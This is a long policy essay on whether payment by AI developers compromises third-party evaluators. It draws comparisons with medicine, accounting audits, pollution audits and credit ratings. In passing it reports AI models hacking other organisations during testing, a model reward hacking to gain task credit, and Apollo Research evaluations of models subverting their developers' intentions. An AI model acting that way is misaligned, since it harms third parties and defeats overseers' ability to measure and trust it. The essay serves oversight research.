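Rosenbaum's position is milder than Rothman's. In IRB Advisor's *The doc who kicked the hornet's nest*, an interview about the essays, she agrees that scientists who develop a treatment should generally not test it in people, because wanting it to succeed can bias their judgment even if no money is involved.

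### Whether a result is true

Who funds a drug trial does not change whether the drug lowers blood pressure. The argument for judging the work and not its funding is strongest when anyone can check the result. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) mentions new mathematical results from an OpenAI system, which came with proofs. Others could check those proofs for mistakes without knowing who had paid for the work.

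Taylor sets those proofs beside the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their systems had hacked other organisations during testing. The argument is much weaker for the disclosures. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, a 2026 article in *Science*, the computer scientist Thorsten Holz credits the labs for reporting the incidents but points out that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify them.

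For medicine, Steinbrook and colleagues rely on Thompson's point that outsiders cannot tell whether money swayed a judgment.

Readers who can't rerun an evaluator's tests well have good reason to ask who paid for them. Suppose one in five new models has a dangerous ability, and a careful evaluator misses it in 10 percent of the models that have it and correctly clears 90 percent of those that don't. A model that this evaluator clears still has a 2.7 percent chance of having the ability. If the hope of another contract makes the evaluator less thorough, so that it misses 40 percent of the dangerous models, that chance rises to 10 percent. A reader who can rerun the tests well doesn't need to rely on either figure.

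This argument works only if payment makes evaluators less thorough, which is an empirical question. Rosenbaum's critics thought evidence from medicine had already answered it. One of them, Roy Poses of Brown University, told the Canadian journal CMAJ that many studies had found industry-funded research more likely to produce positive results. The New Republic, though partly sympathetic to Rosenbaum, also thought she understated the evidence against industry.

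### A charge that nobody can rebut

The comparison with McCarthyism suggests a second objection. Honest work is no defence under the objective-risk test, so a finding of conflict can look like a charge that no evidence could disprove, and people are usually right to distrust such charges.

But evidence about the circumstances can still overturn the finding, for example if the fee is too small to matter or such fees don't tend to sway people. The objection therefore doesn't work against a rule for deciding who needs safeguards.

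The argument is much stronger against readers who treat a conflict of interest as a flaw in the work. Rosenbaum cited a randomised study of how doctors interpret funding disclosures. According to The New Republic, doctors rated studies as less rigorous when they read that industry had funded them. That is a mistake if the studies have the same design, since the source of funding doesn't change the sample size. A doctor could reasonably worry about what the funded study left out, but that is different from doubting its rigour.

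The same mistake could help AI developers. A company that receives a damaging report could point to the evaluator's donors instead of discussing the findings.

NASW's *A ScienceWriters Survey* reports that some editors who sided with Rothman also thought disclosure statements undermined the science and couldn't uncover real misconduct. Even the managing editor of *Science*, which asked its authors for such information, conceded that people trying to get away with something wouldn't disclose it. That seems right, but conflict rules are mostly for honest people whose judgment may drift without their noticing, and those people will usually disclose their conflicts.

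### Losing the experts

Rosenbaum's most practical argument is that companies want to work with the best researchers, so a panel that excludes everyone with industry ties will lose the people who know most.

Her opponents provide some support for this. AlterNet's *Do Corporate Dollars Strangle Scientific Research?* (2000) reported that Jerome Kassirer, as editor of the *New England Journal*, had needed to go to his "sixth choice" to find an editorial writer fully free of financial ties. Fifteen years later, Kassirer and his two co-authors wrote in the *BMJ* reply that finding expert authors without a conflict had sometimes been difficult but was nearly always possible. Both statements can be true in a specialty with many experts, but there may be fewer than three evaluators qualified to run the hardest tests of frontier models.

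AlterNet's other example is thyroid disease, where an editor at *JAMA* struggled to find unbiased experts because nearly all the leading ones had ties to the same drug company. This supports Rosenbaum's case less than it seems to, because if a company pays almost everyone in a field, its payments have helped create the shortage. A rule against paid assessors would give some experts a reason to turn the money down. Rosenbaum herself had a similar reason. She told IRB Advisor that she had wanted to accept an offer to work with industry but couldn't risk her credibility as a writer. She found this absurd, and a company may well have missed out on good advice, but it also meant that one more expert had no tie to industry from that offer.

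The former editors' own rules suggest a compromise. From 1984 the *New England Journal* let authors of research papers have financial ties as long as they disclosed them. In 1990 it barred authors of editorials and review articles from having any financial interest in a company they discussed, or in its competitor. The reason for the difference was that editorials and reviews contain no primary data and rely entirely on the author's judgment. (The journal relaxed the ban in 2002, so that it covered only "significant" interests.)

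An AI evaluation usually contains both results and interpretation. A table of scores with the transcripts behind it resembles a research paper, while the conclusion that a model is safe enough to release is closer to an editorial. So a developer could pay a specialist team to run a difficult test and leave the interpretation to people it doesn't pay. Specialists would still do the work where expertise is scarcest, though the paid team would make many judgment calls while designing the test.

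### Counting money because it is countable

Rosenbaum also worries that, because money is easy to count, reformers overlook other biases that may be just as strong. The effects of most motives are nearly impossible to separate, since nobody can randomly assign some doctors to want tenure and others to want stock returns. She mentions a survey of the boards that approve research on people, which by her account found more bias against industry than in favour of it.

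Thompson and the medical committee already accept most of this complaint, but they start with money because it is easier to regulate. Police similarly measure drivers' speed more often than their attention, although inattention also causes crashes. The complaint is fair when a rule about fees makes people overlook other interests, for example if readers see that an evaluator took no payment and ask nothing else, but it is not a reason to ignore the fee. Whether any evaluator could pass a test that covered every interest is a separate question.

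### What the AI version asks for

Applied to AI, this view sets requirements for the evaluation report. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make outside evaluators' results useful now that key companies have promised them access. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests that policymakers ask what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. It gives the example of a model that does well on Mathematical Olympiad questions. That result doesn't show the common sense or adaptability that a broader claim would require.

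The most detailed list comes from a developer. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) wants standards to require that evaluators state:

- the claim, such as whether they are estimating the limit of a model's ability or comparing two models
- what the tasks involve
- the system they tested, including its tools and safeguards
- the budget, in tokens, attempts, time and money
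- the methods they used to draw out the model's best performance
- how they checked that the result was valid

The list leaves out who paid, but it covers several things that a lenient evaluator might prefer to leave vague, such as the token budget. In hacking tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, and performance was still rising at 100 million. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have made the model look safer. If the report states the budget, a reader can spot this without knowing the evaluator's finances.

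Validity checks can matter even more. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that would take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had completed some tasks through reward hacking, or exploiting a shortcut to get credit without doing the intended work. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. OpenAI wants evaluators to explain which successes they disqualified and why, so that readers can see how much the estimate depends on the reviewers' judgment.

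OpenAI qualifies its list as "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", which would let a developer withhold whatever it considers sensitive. The playbook also isn't meant to settle how outsiders should evaluate misalignment, the subject of much of embedded evaluators' current work.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, goes further and argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views. She expects this to show which evaluators are competent and to make it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. It would also help with the problem of the ten honest evaluators, because readers could see which of them had tested less hard. Cotra isn't defending paid evaluation, and METR refuses fees. An evaluator could both publish its evidence and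 refuse payment.

Having several evaluators who may disagree, as the open letter on embedded evaluators proposed, would also help. If two teams see the same evidence and reach different conclusions, readers learn which conclusions depend on judgment. Agreement is less informative when the developer picked both teams.

### What outsiders can repeat

This view depends on outsiders being able to inspect the work. Cotra acknowledges that outsiders will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, and that METR's report on the Hugging Face attack didn't include its prompts or code. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, it relies on evaluators to share evidence and reasoned conclusions.

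How much an outsider can repeat varies within a single evaluation.

| Part of the evaluation | Can an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|
| A published test on a released model | Yes, if the report gives the settings and budget |
| A private test on a released model | Only with the test owner's help, though an outsider can build a similar test |
| A test on an unreleased model | Not before release, and afterwards only if the released version matches |
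| A test on a version without safeguards | Only if the developer shares that version |
| Conclusions from interviews and internal records | No, unless the developer grants similar access |

Once a test is public, its answers may end up in a model's training data, so a model may score well only because it has memorised them. OpenAI therefore recommends private or newly written tasks where possible. These make scores more trustworthy but harder for others to reproduce. Private tests can also bring back the conflict of interest. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns that companies running hidden tests may have business relationships with the AI firms they rank, and that their results may favour models trained on data the testing companies supplied.

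Waiting for the model's release doesn't fully solve the problem in the third row either. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that developers submit a model at least a week before launch, but calls it "a nontrivial problem" to verify that the public gets nearly the same model.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research falls mostly in the last row. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of a combined capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Cotra's approach requires publishing that range so that readers can see how much the answer depends on the analyst's choices.

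They cannot do the same for the evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. A second opinion would be most useful for evidence like that, which also gives an evaluator's interests the most room to influence the conclusion.

The public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report show how much redaction can hide. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". That sentence left out the central estimate given in the private version, which was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the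 private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

METR was also able to disagree with Anthropic because it had read the private version of the Risk Report and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

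Redactions don't always matter this much. Lucas Sato, who worked on METR's evaluation of GPT-5, listed what METR had removed from that report, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. He said none of it affected the conclusions, but readers have to take METR's word for that as well.

Outsiders can still criticise an argument whose evidence is public. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Any competent statistician could raise such objections if the report described the survey properly, and the objections would be just as sound if the statistician worked for a rival.

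New technology may make it possible to check more of evaluators' work. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy from developers as much as developers need it from them, since otherwise it is hard to trust the evaluators' independence or results. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments. In principle, such an environment can run a secret test on a secret model without revealing the test to the developer or the model to the evaluator. If the developer agreed, a second evaluator could then repeat a test in the table's second or third row.

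This wouldn't help with interviews or with internal records that support several interpretations. To check conclusions based on such confidential evidence, someone else would have to see it, as the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee will when it receives Transluce's unredacted report. The public would then have to rely on the committee's judgment as well as the evaluator's.

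## To whom a paid evaluator owes its judgment

If readers have to trust an evaluator's judgment, it matters whether the evaluator owes them anything. The primary interest in an AI evaluation is an accurate account of the model's capabilities and risks, but an evaluator could give that account only to the developer. Whether the developer's fee conflicts with the evaluator's duty depends on who is supposed to receive the account and who decides that.

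### A duty to someone

The idea of a conflict of interest comes from fiduciary law, which governs people entrusted with power over someone else's property or affairs. The law professor Marc Rodwin, in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* (2018), explains that courts required fiduciaries to be loyal and could make them pay for harm caused by disloyalty. Courts also made rules to keep fiduciaries away from temptation, and these became the modern rules on conflicts of interest. Lawmakers and private organisations later applied many of them to other people with a legal duty to serve a particular party or perform a particular role, such as public servants and clinical researchers.

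Under Rodwin's definition, someone has a conflict of interest if they are obliged to serve a party or perform a role and have incentives or competing loyalties that encourage them to breach that obligation. A person with competing interests but no such obligation does not have a conflict of interest.

Rodwin objects that the medical definition, which Thompson wrote and the National Academies committee adapted, replaces obligation with a "primary interest", making a threatened breach of duty look like a competition between two interests. He also argues that the definition concentrates on biased judgment and leaves out disloyalty, and that it tends to minimise regulation because it is hard to know when an influence is undue.

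The complaint about regulation seems overstated, since the committee requires only a risk of undue influence, not proof that it happened. The complaint about loyalty matters more for AI. An evaluator could conclude without bias that a model is dangerous, then help the developer hide that conclusion. If the evaluator owed its readers loyalty, it would have betrayed them even though its judgment was sound.

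In a passage that Rodwin quotes, Thompson wrote that a professional's duties determine the primary interest. The two definitions therefore usually give the same result for doctors, because people broadly agree on what a doctor owes a patient. AI evaluators don't yet have a settled profession with agreed duties, so somebody has to establish what they owe, and to whom, before anyone can apply the objective-risk test to their fees.

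Michael Davis, co-author of *Conflict of Interest in Four Professions*, also bases his definition on a relationship. His standard view is that a person has a conflict when they must exercise judgment on another's behalf and have an interest that tends to interfere with that judgment, according to Metapsychology's review of *Conflict of Interest in the Professions*, which Davis edited with Andrew Stark.

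*Michael Davis' Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"* applies this reasoning to an engineering professor. A university vice-president wants the professor to join a committee that awards grants from a limited fund, although the professor is applying for one. The professor might unintentionally judge rival proposals too harshly, or too leniently in an effort to be fair. Either way, the professor's judgment is less reliable, and the employer needs a warning. The employer can then find someone else, or accept the conflict and take precautions. Davis insists that this choice belongs to the employer, though the professor must also avoid bringing the profession into disrepute. Davis would have the professor decline the seat or withdraw the grant application.

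In this case, Davis assumes that the professor has no client besides the university, because the wider academic community is "more like the public than a client". An AI developer could similarly argue that it is the evaluator's only client and that the readers are members of the public. If so, the developer can consent to the conflict that its fee creates. A critic of paid evaluation therefore has to show that the evaluator exercises judgment on the readers' behalf.

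*Defining Conflicts of Interest in Terms of Judgment* (Schwab, 2019) builds on Davis's account but defines conflicts more broadly, by their threat to good judgment. The critic might adopt this definition because it would make it easier to find a conflict in an evaluator's work. But the relationship would still matter for deciding who is entitled to accept the risk to that judgment.

### Consultants, assessors and evaluators who are both

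According to Metapsychology's summary, Stark points out that conflicts of interest vary with whom a profession serves and whether its members act as judges, advocates, service providers or diagnosticians. AI evaluators can be diagnosticians for the developer, judges for the public, or both.

A consultant looks for faults so that the developer can fix them. If the invented evaluator earns its $3 million this way, the developer wants the work done well, so the fee doesn't conflict with the evaluator's duty to the developer. The consultant can still have other conflicts, for example if it recommends a monitoring tool that it also sells. It might also soften bad news for the manager who renews its contract and wants the model launched on time. But this lets down the developer, which can protect itself by having someone other than that manager hire the consultant. A careless consultant may also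 endanger the public, which is a good reason to regulate the developer's safety work, whoever does it.

An assessor writes a report that outsiders use to decide whether to buy, regulate or trust a model. Here the fee does create a conflict, because it gives the assessor a reason to withhold bad news that readers have an interest in hearing. Under the earlier assumptions, a harsh report would cost the hypothetical evaluator an expected $600,000. The developer's consent doesn't resolve the conflict, because the risk falls mainly on the readers, who haven't consented.

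An evaluator that also advises developers might advise one on a filter against dangerous requests and later publish a report on whether the filter works. If it doesn't, the evaluator has to criticise its own advice in public. Accountants would call this a self-review threat. Under the objective-risk test, the evaluator's stake in its own advice is a secondary interest.

The two jobs can also require opposite things. Suppose the evaluator finds a flaw in a model that people are already using. The developer wants time to fix it before publication, while users would benefit from a warning now. The National Academies committee would call this a conflict of obligation, not a conflict of interest. Rodwin counts divided loyalties as conflicts of interest, including those between two official duties. So an unpaid evaluator with both jobs may have a conflict of interest under the legal definition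 but not under the objective-risk test, which focuses on secondary interests.

Rodwin's example is a doctor who enrols her own patient in a drug trial. As a clinician she should give the patient the best treatment, but as a researcher she follows a plan designed to produce knowledge, and the patient may do worse as a result. Patients and doctors often confuse the two roles and believe the trial is meant to help the patient.

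People have made a similar mistake about AI evaluators. Some thought that METR had audited GPT-4 and Claude in its early work on them. METR replied that it hadn't, and called the work informal pilots or research collaborations. It had lacked the access that a proper evaluation needs, and it never saw the final version of GPT-4. It had also worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no "right or responsibility" to tell anyone outside the labs what it found.

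Evaluators now often write for both the developer and the public. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR first prepared a private report for each company, then wrote the public version after the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Transluce likewise promises insights "to the company and to the public" from its pilot at OpenAI. Giving the developer the findings first does little harm if the public eventually gets the same conclusions. The conflict is more serious when an evaluator recommends a fix and later grades it.

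### Goodfire and Apollo Research

OpenAI's November agreements include one evaluator that is mostly a consultant and one that is mostly an assessor. Goodfire, the consultant, produces assessments mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, according to the part of the announcement Mowshowitz quotes. If OpenAI pays Goodfire for this, the payment doesn't conflict with Goodfire's duty to OpenAI. A conflict would arise to the extent that outsiders are meant to rely on what Goodfire publishes.

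Apollo Research has committed to publishing two reports. One will cover whether training gave OpenAI's models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions, and the other will cover evaluations, internal use and whether anyone could detect subversion. Each report will set out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions that Apollo Research couldn't assess. These reports are clearly for outsiders, so a fee from OpenAI would create a conflict of interest. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI is paying one.

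Apollo Research has also worked with OpenAI before, on joint research that tested the training methods OpenAI uses to prevent scheming. The new pilot builds on that research. If the pilot contradicts the earlier findings, Apollo Research will have to correct its own work. That is a milder problem than grading a safeguard it had designed, but readers should still know about it.

The difference between the two evaluators is easy to miss because OpenAI describes all four of its assessors as organisations that will "independently evaluate" its models and safeguards. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also presents these agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord. If Goodfire's work for internal researchers counts towards the accord's pledge on independent evaluators, OpenAI gets public credit for what is largely consulting.

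A developer shouldn't be able to buy private advice and then cite it as independent assurance. To prevent this, the contract could require both sides to agree on the evaluator's role before the work starts, and bar the developer from citing a consultant's findings as an outside assessment. That ban would also help a consultant that didn't want to become an assessor, since it can't otherwise control what the developer says about its work.

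### The public watchdog

Clients pay auditors, but auditors owe their main duty to other people. The best-known American statement of this duty comes from the U.S. Supreme Court in *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984). The Internal Revenue Service had checked the tax returns of Amerada Hess, an oil company, and found $7,830 in questionable payments. It opened a criminal investigation and demanded the files of the company's auditor, Arthur Young, including papers analysing the weak points of the company's tax position.

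Amerada told the auditor not to give the papers to the government. An appeals court protected them, partly because it thought companies would be less frank with auditors if the government could read such papers. The court borrowed from a rule that lets lawyers shield the work they do to prepare a case.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the comparison of auditors with lawyers. A lawyer is the client's confidential adviser and advocate, who must present the client's case in the best light. An auditor who certifies a company's public accounts takes on "a public responsibility transcending any employment relationship with the client" and owes ultimate allegiance to the company's creditors and shareholders and to the investing public. The Court called this a "public watchdog" function and held that it demands total independence from the client at all times.

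The Court identified whom the auditor serves, although the case was about access to papers and companies kept paying their auditors afterward. In Davis's terms, investors are among the people on whose behalf the auditor exercises judgment, so the client cannot consent to a conflict of interest for them. Under the objective-risk test, an accurate opinion for investors is the primary interest, and the client's fee creates a conflict that needs safeguards.

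In answer to the worry about frankness, the Court reasoned that responsible managers wouldn't risk withholding information from their auditor, who then couldn't issue a clean opinion and would have to warn investors of possible problems. Apollo Research has a similar power, because it can tell readers when OpenAI's restrictions have weakened its conclusions. But the warning is probably less of a threat to OpenAI. Securities rules require public companies to file accounts that an independent accountant has audited, whereas an AI developer can usually release a model even if its evaluator complains.

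That legal requirement is also a large part of why the auditor has a public duty. An AI evaluator doesn't become a public watchdog through an analogy to accountants alone, so its duty must have another source.

### Where a public duty could come from

Illinois law comes closest to the model for financial auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, mandates annual independent audits of major frontier developers. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* adds that the act has rules on access and on keeping and publishing the results. The audit requirement applies to the developers, much as securities law requires companies to file audited accounts. A court could borrow the reasoning in *Arthur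 Young* and hold that an auditor whose results must be published owes the public its judgment. If a court did so and the developers paid for these audits, the fee would conflict with a legal duty.

The Illinois mandate doesn't automatically give the same duty to evaluators who work inside OpenAI or Anthropic under voluntary agreements. In the EU, the AI Office is still working out how to judge whether external evaluators are qualified and independent.

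A licensing system can impose duties on people in a role and remove those who breach them. California's governor signed two laws on 9 September that set up something like this. SB 813 gives the state until 2028 to start certifying independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. According to the Transparency Coalition, it also bars anyone who isn't registered from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia has only ordered a study of licensing, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

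Who the registry covers will depend on what counts as an audit. METR has said its early work was not an audit, and OpenAI calls its current arrangements "embedded assessments". If the definition is narrow, an evaluator could do much of an auditor's work under another name without owing any of an auditor's duties.

The known terms of existing contracts between developers and evaluators mostly protect the developer's secrets and permit the evaluator to publish. These terms improve on METR's early agreements, and Apollo Research regards its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the pilot. But a right to publish doesn't oblige the evaluator to do so. If an evaluator quietly dropped an unwelcome finding, the developer would have little reason to complain, and readers usually couldn't enforce a contract they hadn't signed.

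Transluce's arrangement goes a little further, since its complete findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee as well as to the company. That gives it an audience other than the executives whose work it assesses. A contract could go further still and require the evaluator to publish its main conclusions by a fixed date, subject to narrow redactions.

For evaluators now working inside frontier developers, the clearest source of a duty to readers is their public promises. Transluce, for example, promised to report what access OpenAI refused. Apollo Research argues that developers should involve third parties in examining training runs or verifying safety claims, and says it intends to do such work itself. An organisation that offers to check a developer's claims invites others to rely on its judgment, so it can't reasonably say afterwards that it owed that judgment only to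 whoever paid.

Such a duty is real but hard to enforce. Readers can stop trusting an evaluator that breaks its promises, but the developer can keep hiring it. The duty is also vague unless the evaluator identifies the people it means to serve. American auditors address their opinions to a company's shareholders and board. AI evaluators could similarly state on the first page of each report who commissioned it, who paid for it and who is entitled to rely on it.

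## Whether payment by the assessed party changes what assessors report

Knowing who paid for a report helps readers only if payment tends to change what evaluators write. Many people in AI evaluation think it won't if the fee is the same whatever the evaluator finds, because the evaluator then has nothing to gain from a favorable report. OpenAI and the AI Evaluator Forum letter both rule out payment that depends on findings, and GovAI recommends the same minimum.

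### The next contract

A fixed fee removes the incentive for the current contract, but the prospect of renewal restores part of it. In the earlier example, an unfavourable report cut the invented evaluator's chance of keeping its $3 million contract from 90 to 70 percent, an expected loss of $600,000. If the chance fell to 60 percent instead, the expected loss would be (0.9 − 0.6) × $3 million, or $900,000, which is 18 percent of the evaluator's annual income.

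A one-year estimate probably understates the cost. If the developer normally has a 90 percent chance of renewing and never returns after leaving, each renewal is worth $30 million in expected fees over the life of the relationship. Cutting the chance of renewal from 90 to 60 percent then costs the evaluator $9 million. The true figure would be lower because a real evaluator would discount future fees. It would be lower still if the evaluator could sell its time to someone else, but there are few other buyers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that independent evaluation currently relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies.

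A non-renewable contract would remove this incentive. GovAI discusses a similar approach, rotating evaluators, but notes that each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems and that there must be enough evaluators to take turns.

These sums measure the incentive to report favourably, not how evaluators respond to it. In the hypothetical case Bak-Coleman uses to argue against AEF-1, the founder writes a favourable evaluation after worrying that he won't be invited back. A real evaluator might publish unfavourable findings and accept the loss. Researchers have mostly had to study other kinds of assessor to find out how often people give in to this incentive.

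### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to send the regulator a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The rules included safeguards that people now propose for AI. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify auditors who filed false reports. Even so, auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements.

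Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try something else. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, picked about half at random, and changed four things for those plants:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, nearly twice the average price and enough to cover the work.
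- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

At the plants that kept the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent met the limit for airborne particles. The colleges visited the same plants and found that 59 percent exceeded the limit. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

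Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. The plants also polluted less, and most of that reduction came from the dirtiest ones, which faced the greatest risk from an accurate report.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare a firm with itself. The same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at the plants with the new rules. Honest firms replacing dishonest ones therefore can't explain the change. (When the researchers compared these firms' readings with the colleges' readings, the estimate was less precise and could have been due to chance.)

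The experiment cannot show which of the four changes caused the effect, because every treated plant got all four. Random assignment stopped plants from choosing a lenient auditor. Payment from a central pool meant that an auditor's income no longer depended on pleasing the plant, and the higher fee covered the cost of real measurements. Repeat visits made lying riskier. Separate but weaker evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus had an effect, since reported pollution at the treated plants rose sharply just when the bonus began, while reports from the other plants stayed flat. But nobody randomised that timing, so something else could have changed at the start of the year. Tentative evidence also suggests that the repeat visits had an effect of their own.

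Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on one another. Paying auditors from a central pool would do little if plants could still choose a lenient one, and repeat visits are a weak deterrent if a reputation for leniency still brings auditors business. The experiment therefore supports reforms that stop the assessed company from choosing or paying its assessor and also add checks, as a clearinghouse might. It gives much less support to having evaluators refuse the fee while developers still choose them.

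The size of the effect almost certainly doesn't carry over to AI. These auditors appear to have made up readings for very little money, in a market with dozens of competing firms. AI evaluators publish under their own names for expert readers, so they are less likely to make up results outright. But an evaluator can make a model look safer by stopping a test early, which is harder to detect than a false chimney reading.

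The repeat visits are probably the easiest part to copy. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's tests without warning, if the developer gave it the same access.

### Bond ratings

The credit rating market looks more like AI evaluation than Gujarat's audit market does, because a few specialised firms publish judgments under their own names and work repeatedly for the same clients. A rating is a judgment of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors once paid for ratings, but in 1970 the agency Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974.

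For four years, Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings and S&P did not. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The average increase was about 20 percent of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. This increase saved an issuer roughly a tenth of a percentage point in interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

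The switch wasn't random, and other things may have changed at S&P in 1974. But using Moody's as a benchmark rules out changes that affected all bonds, and S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. A general policy change at S&P would be unlikely to produce that pattern. The comparison doesn't establish which ratings were right, because S&P could have been too harsh when investors were paying.

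Investors have their own reasons to want a particular rating. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulations make some investors hold extra capital against low-rated bonds, so an investor who wants the higher return also wants a good rating. An AI evaluator paid by the readers of its reports could likewise face pressure from a customer who had already built a product on the model and wanted to hear that it was safe.

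The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends charging issuers for ratings. It argues that this produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, and that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, bonds with better ratings defaulted less often over ten years. That shows that the agencies ranked the bonds sensibly, but not that they set the ratings at the right level, because an agency could rate every bond one category too high and still get the order right. A buyer choosing between two AI models may need only the order, but a regulator deciding whether a model is safe enough to release needs to know how safe it is.

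Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, studied repeat business and found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than similar companies, but didn't default less often. If their ratings were better because the agency had learned over the years that they were sound, they should have defaulted less. The ratings benefit was larger for companies with more reason to press the agency or manipulate the information they gave it. Investors seem to have noticed, because they paid less for these companies' bonds and relied less on the rating as the relationship grew longer.

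Mählmann's results fit the worry about renewal, but money may not be the whole explanation, because a company that has dealt with an agency for years knows what the agency looks for. An AI developer could likewise learn an evaluator's tests, even if the evaluator worked for free.

### Drug trials

Medicine has by far the most studies of funding and results. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, combined 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies with different funders. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27 percent more likely to report that the product worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. They had too little data on harmful side effects to detect a difference.

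The reviewers also used standard checklists to look for flaws in the studies' methods. Industry-sponsored studies did about as well as the others overall and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment), but their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. A careful reader who relied on a checklist and ignored funding would therefore have missed whatever made the sponsored studies more favourable.

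Trials funded by drug companies might report better results because companies pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) accounts for this by comparing trials of exactly the same drugs under different funders. For example, the drug company Wyeth was the only funder of fourteen trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac, and Effexor did better in twelve. It did better in only one of three trials with other funding. Across many antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49 percent more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial.

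Most of that gap came from selective publication. When Oostrom added unpublished trials to the data, much of the effect of sponsorship disappeared. On the features Oostrom could observe, such as dose, trial length and patients' age, sponsors' trials didn't differ from others in ways that favoured their drugs. The effect also shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials before starting them.

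For AI, this suggests that readers can get a slanted picture even when the evaluator is honest. A developer could commission ten tests and let only the seven reassuring ones reach the public, without anyone distorting a result. OpenAI's power to approve publications under its 2025 terms could therefore matter more than the fees it pays. Evaluators could remedy this with little effort by publishing a list of the questions they intend to answer before they start, as Apollo Research has partly done by committing to two reports from its pilot at OpenAI.

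In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 92 percent of the trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80 percent of those funded partly by industry. Applied Clinical Trials reported on research into lead investigators' personal financial ties to drug makers, such as consulting income, speaking fees and shares. Trials whose lead investigators had such ties had about three times the odds of a positive result, even after the researchers accounted for who funded the trial, though the range of uncertainty was wide (1.4 to 7.9 times). This finding is relevant to small AI evaluators because a client's fee largely becomes the staff's income.

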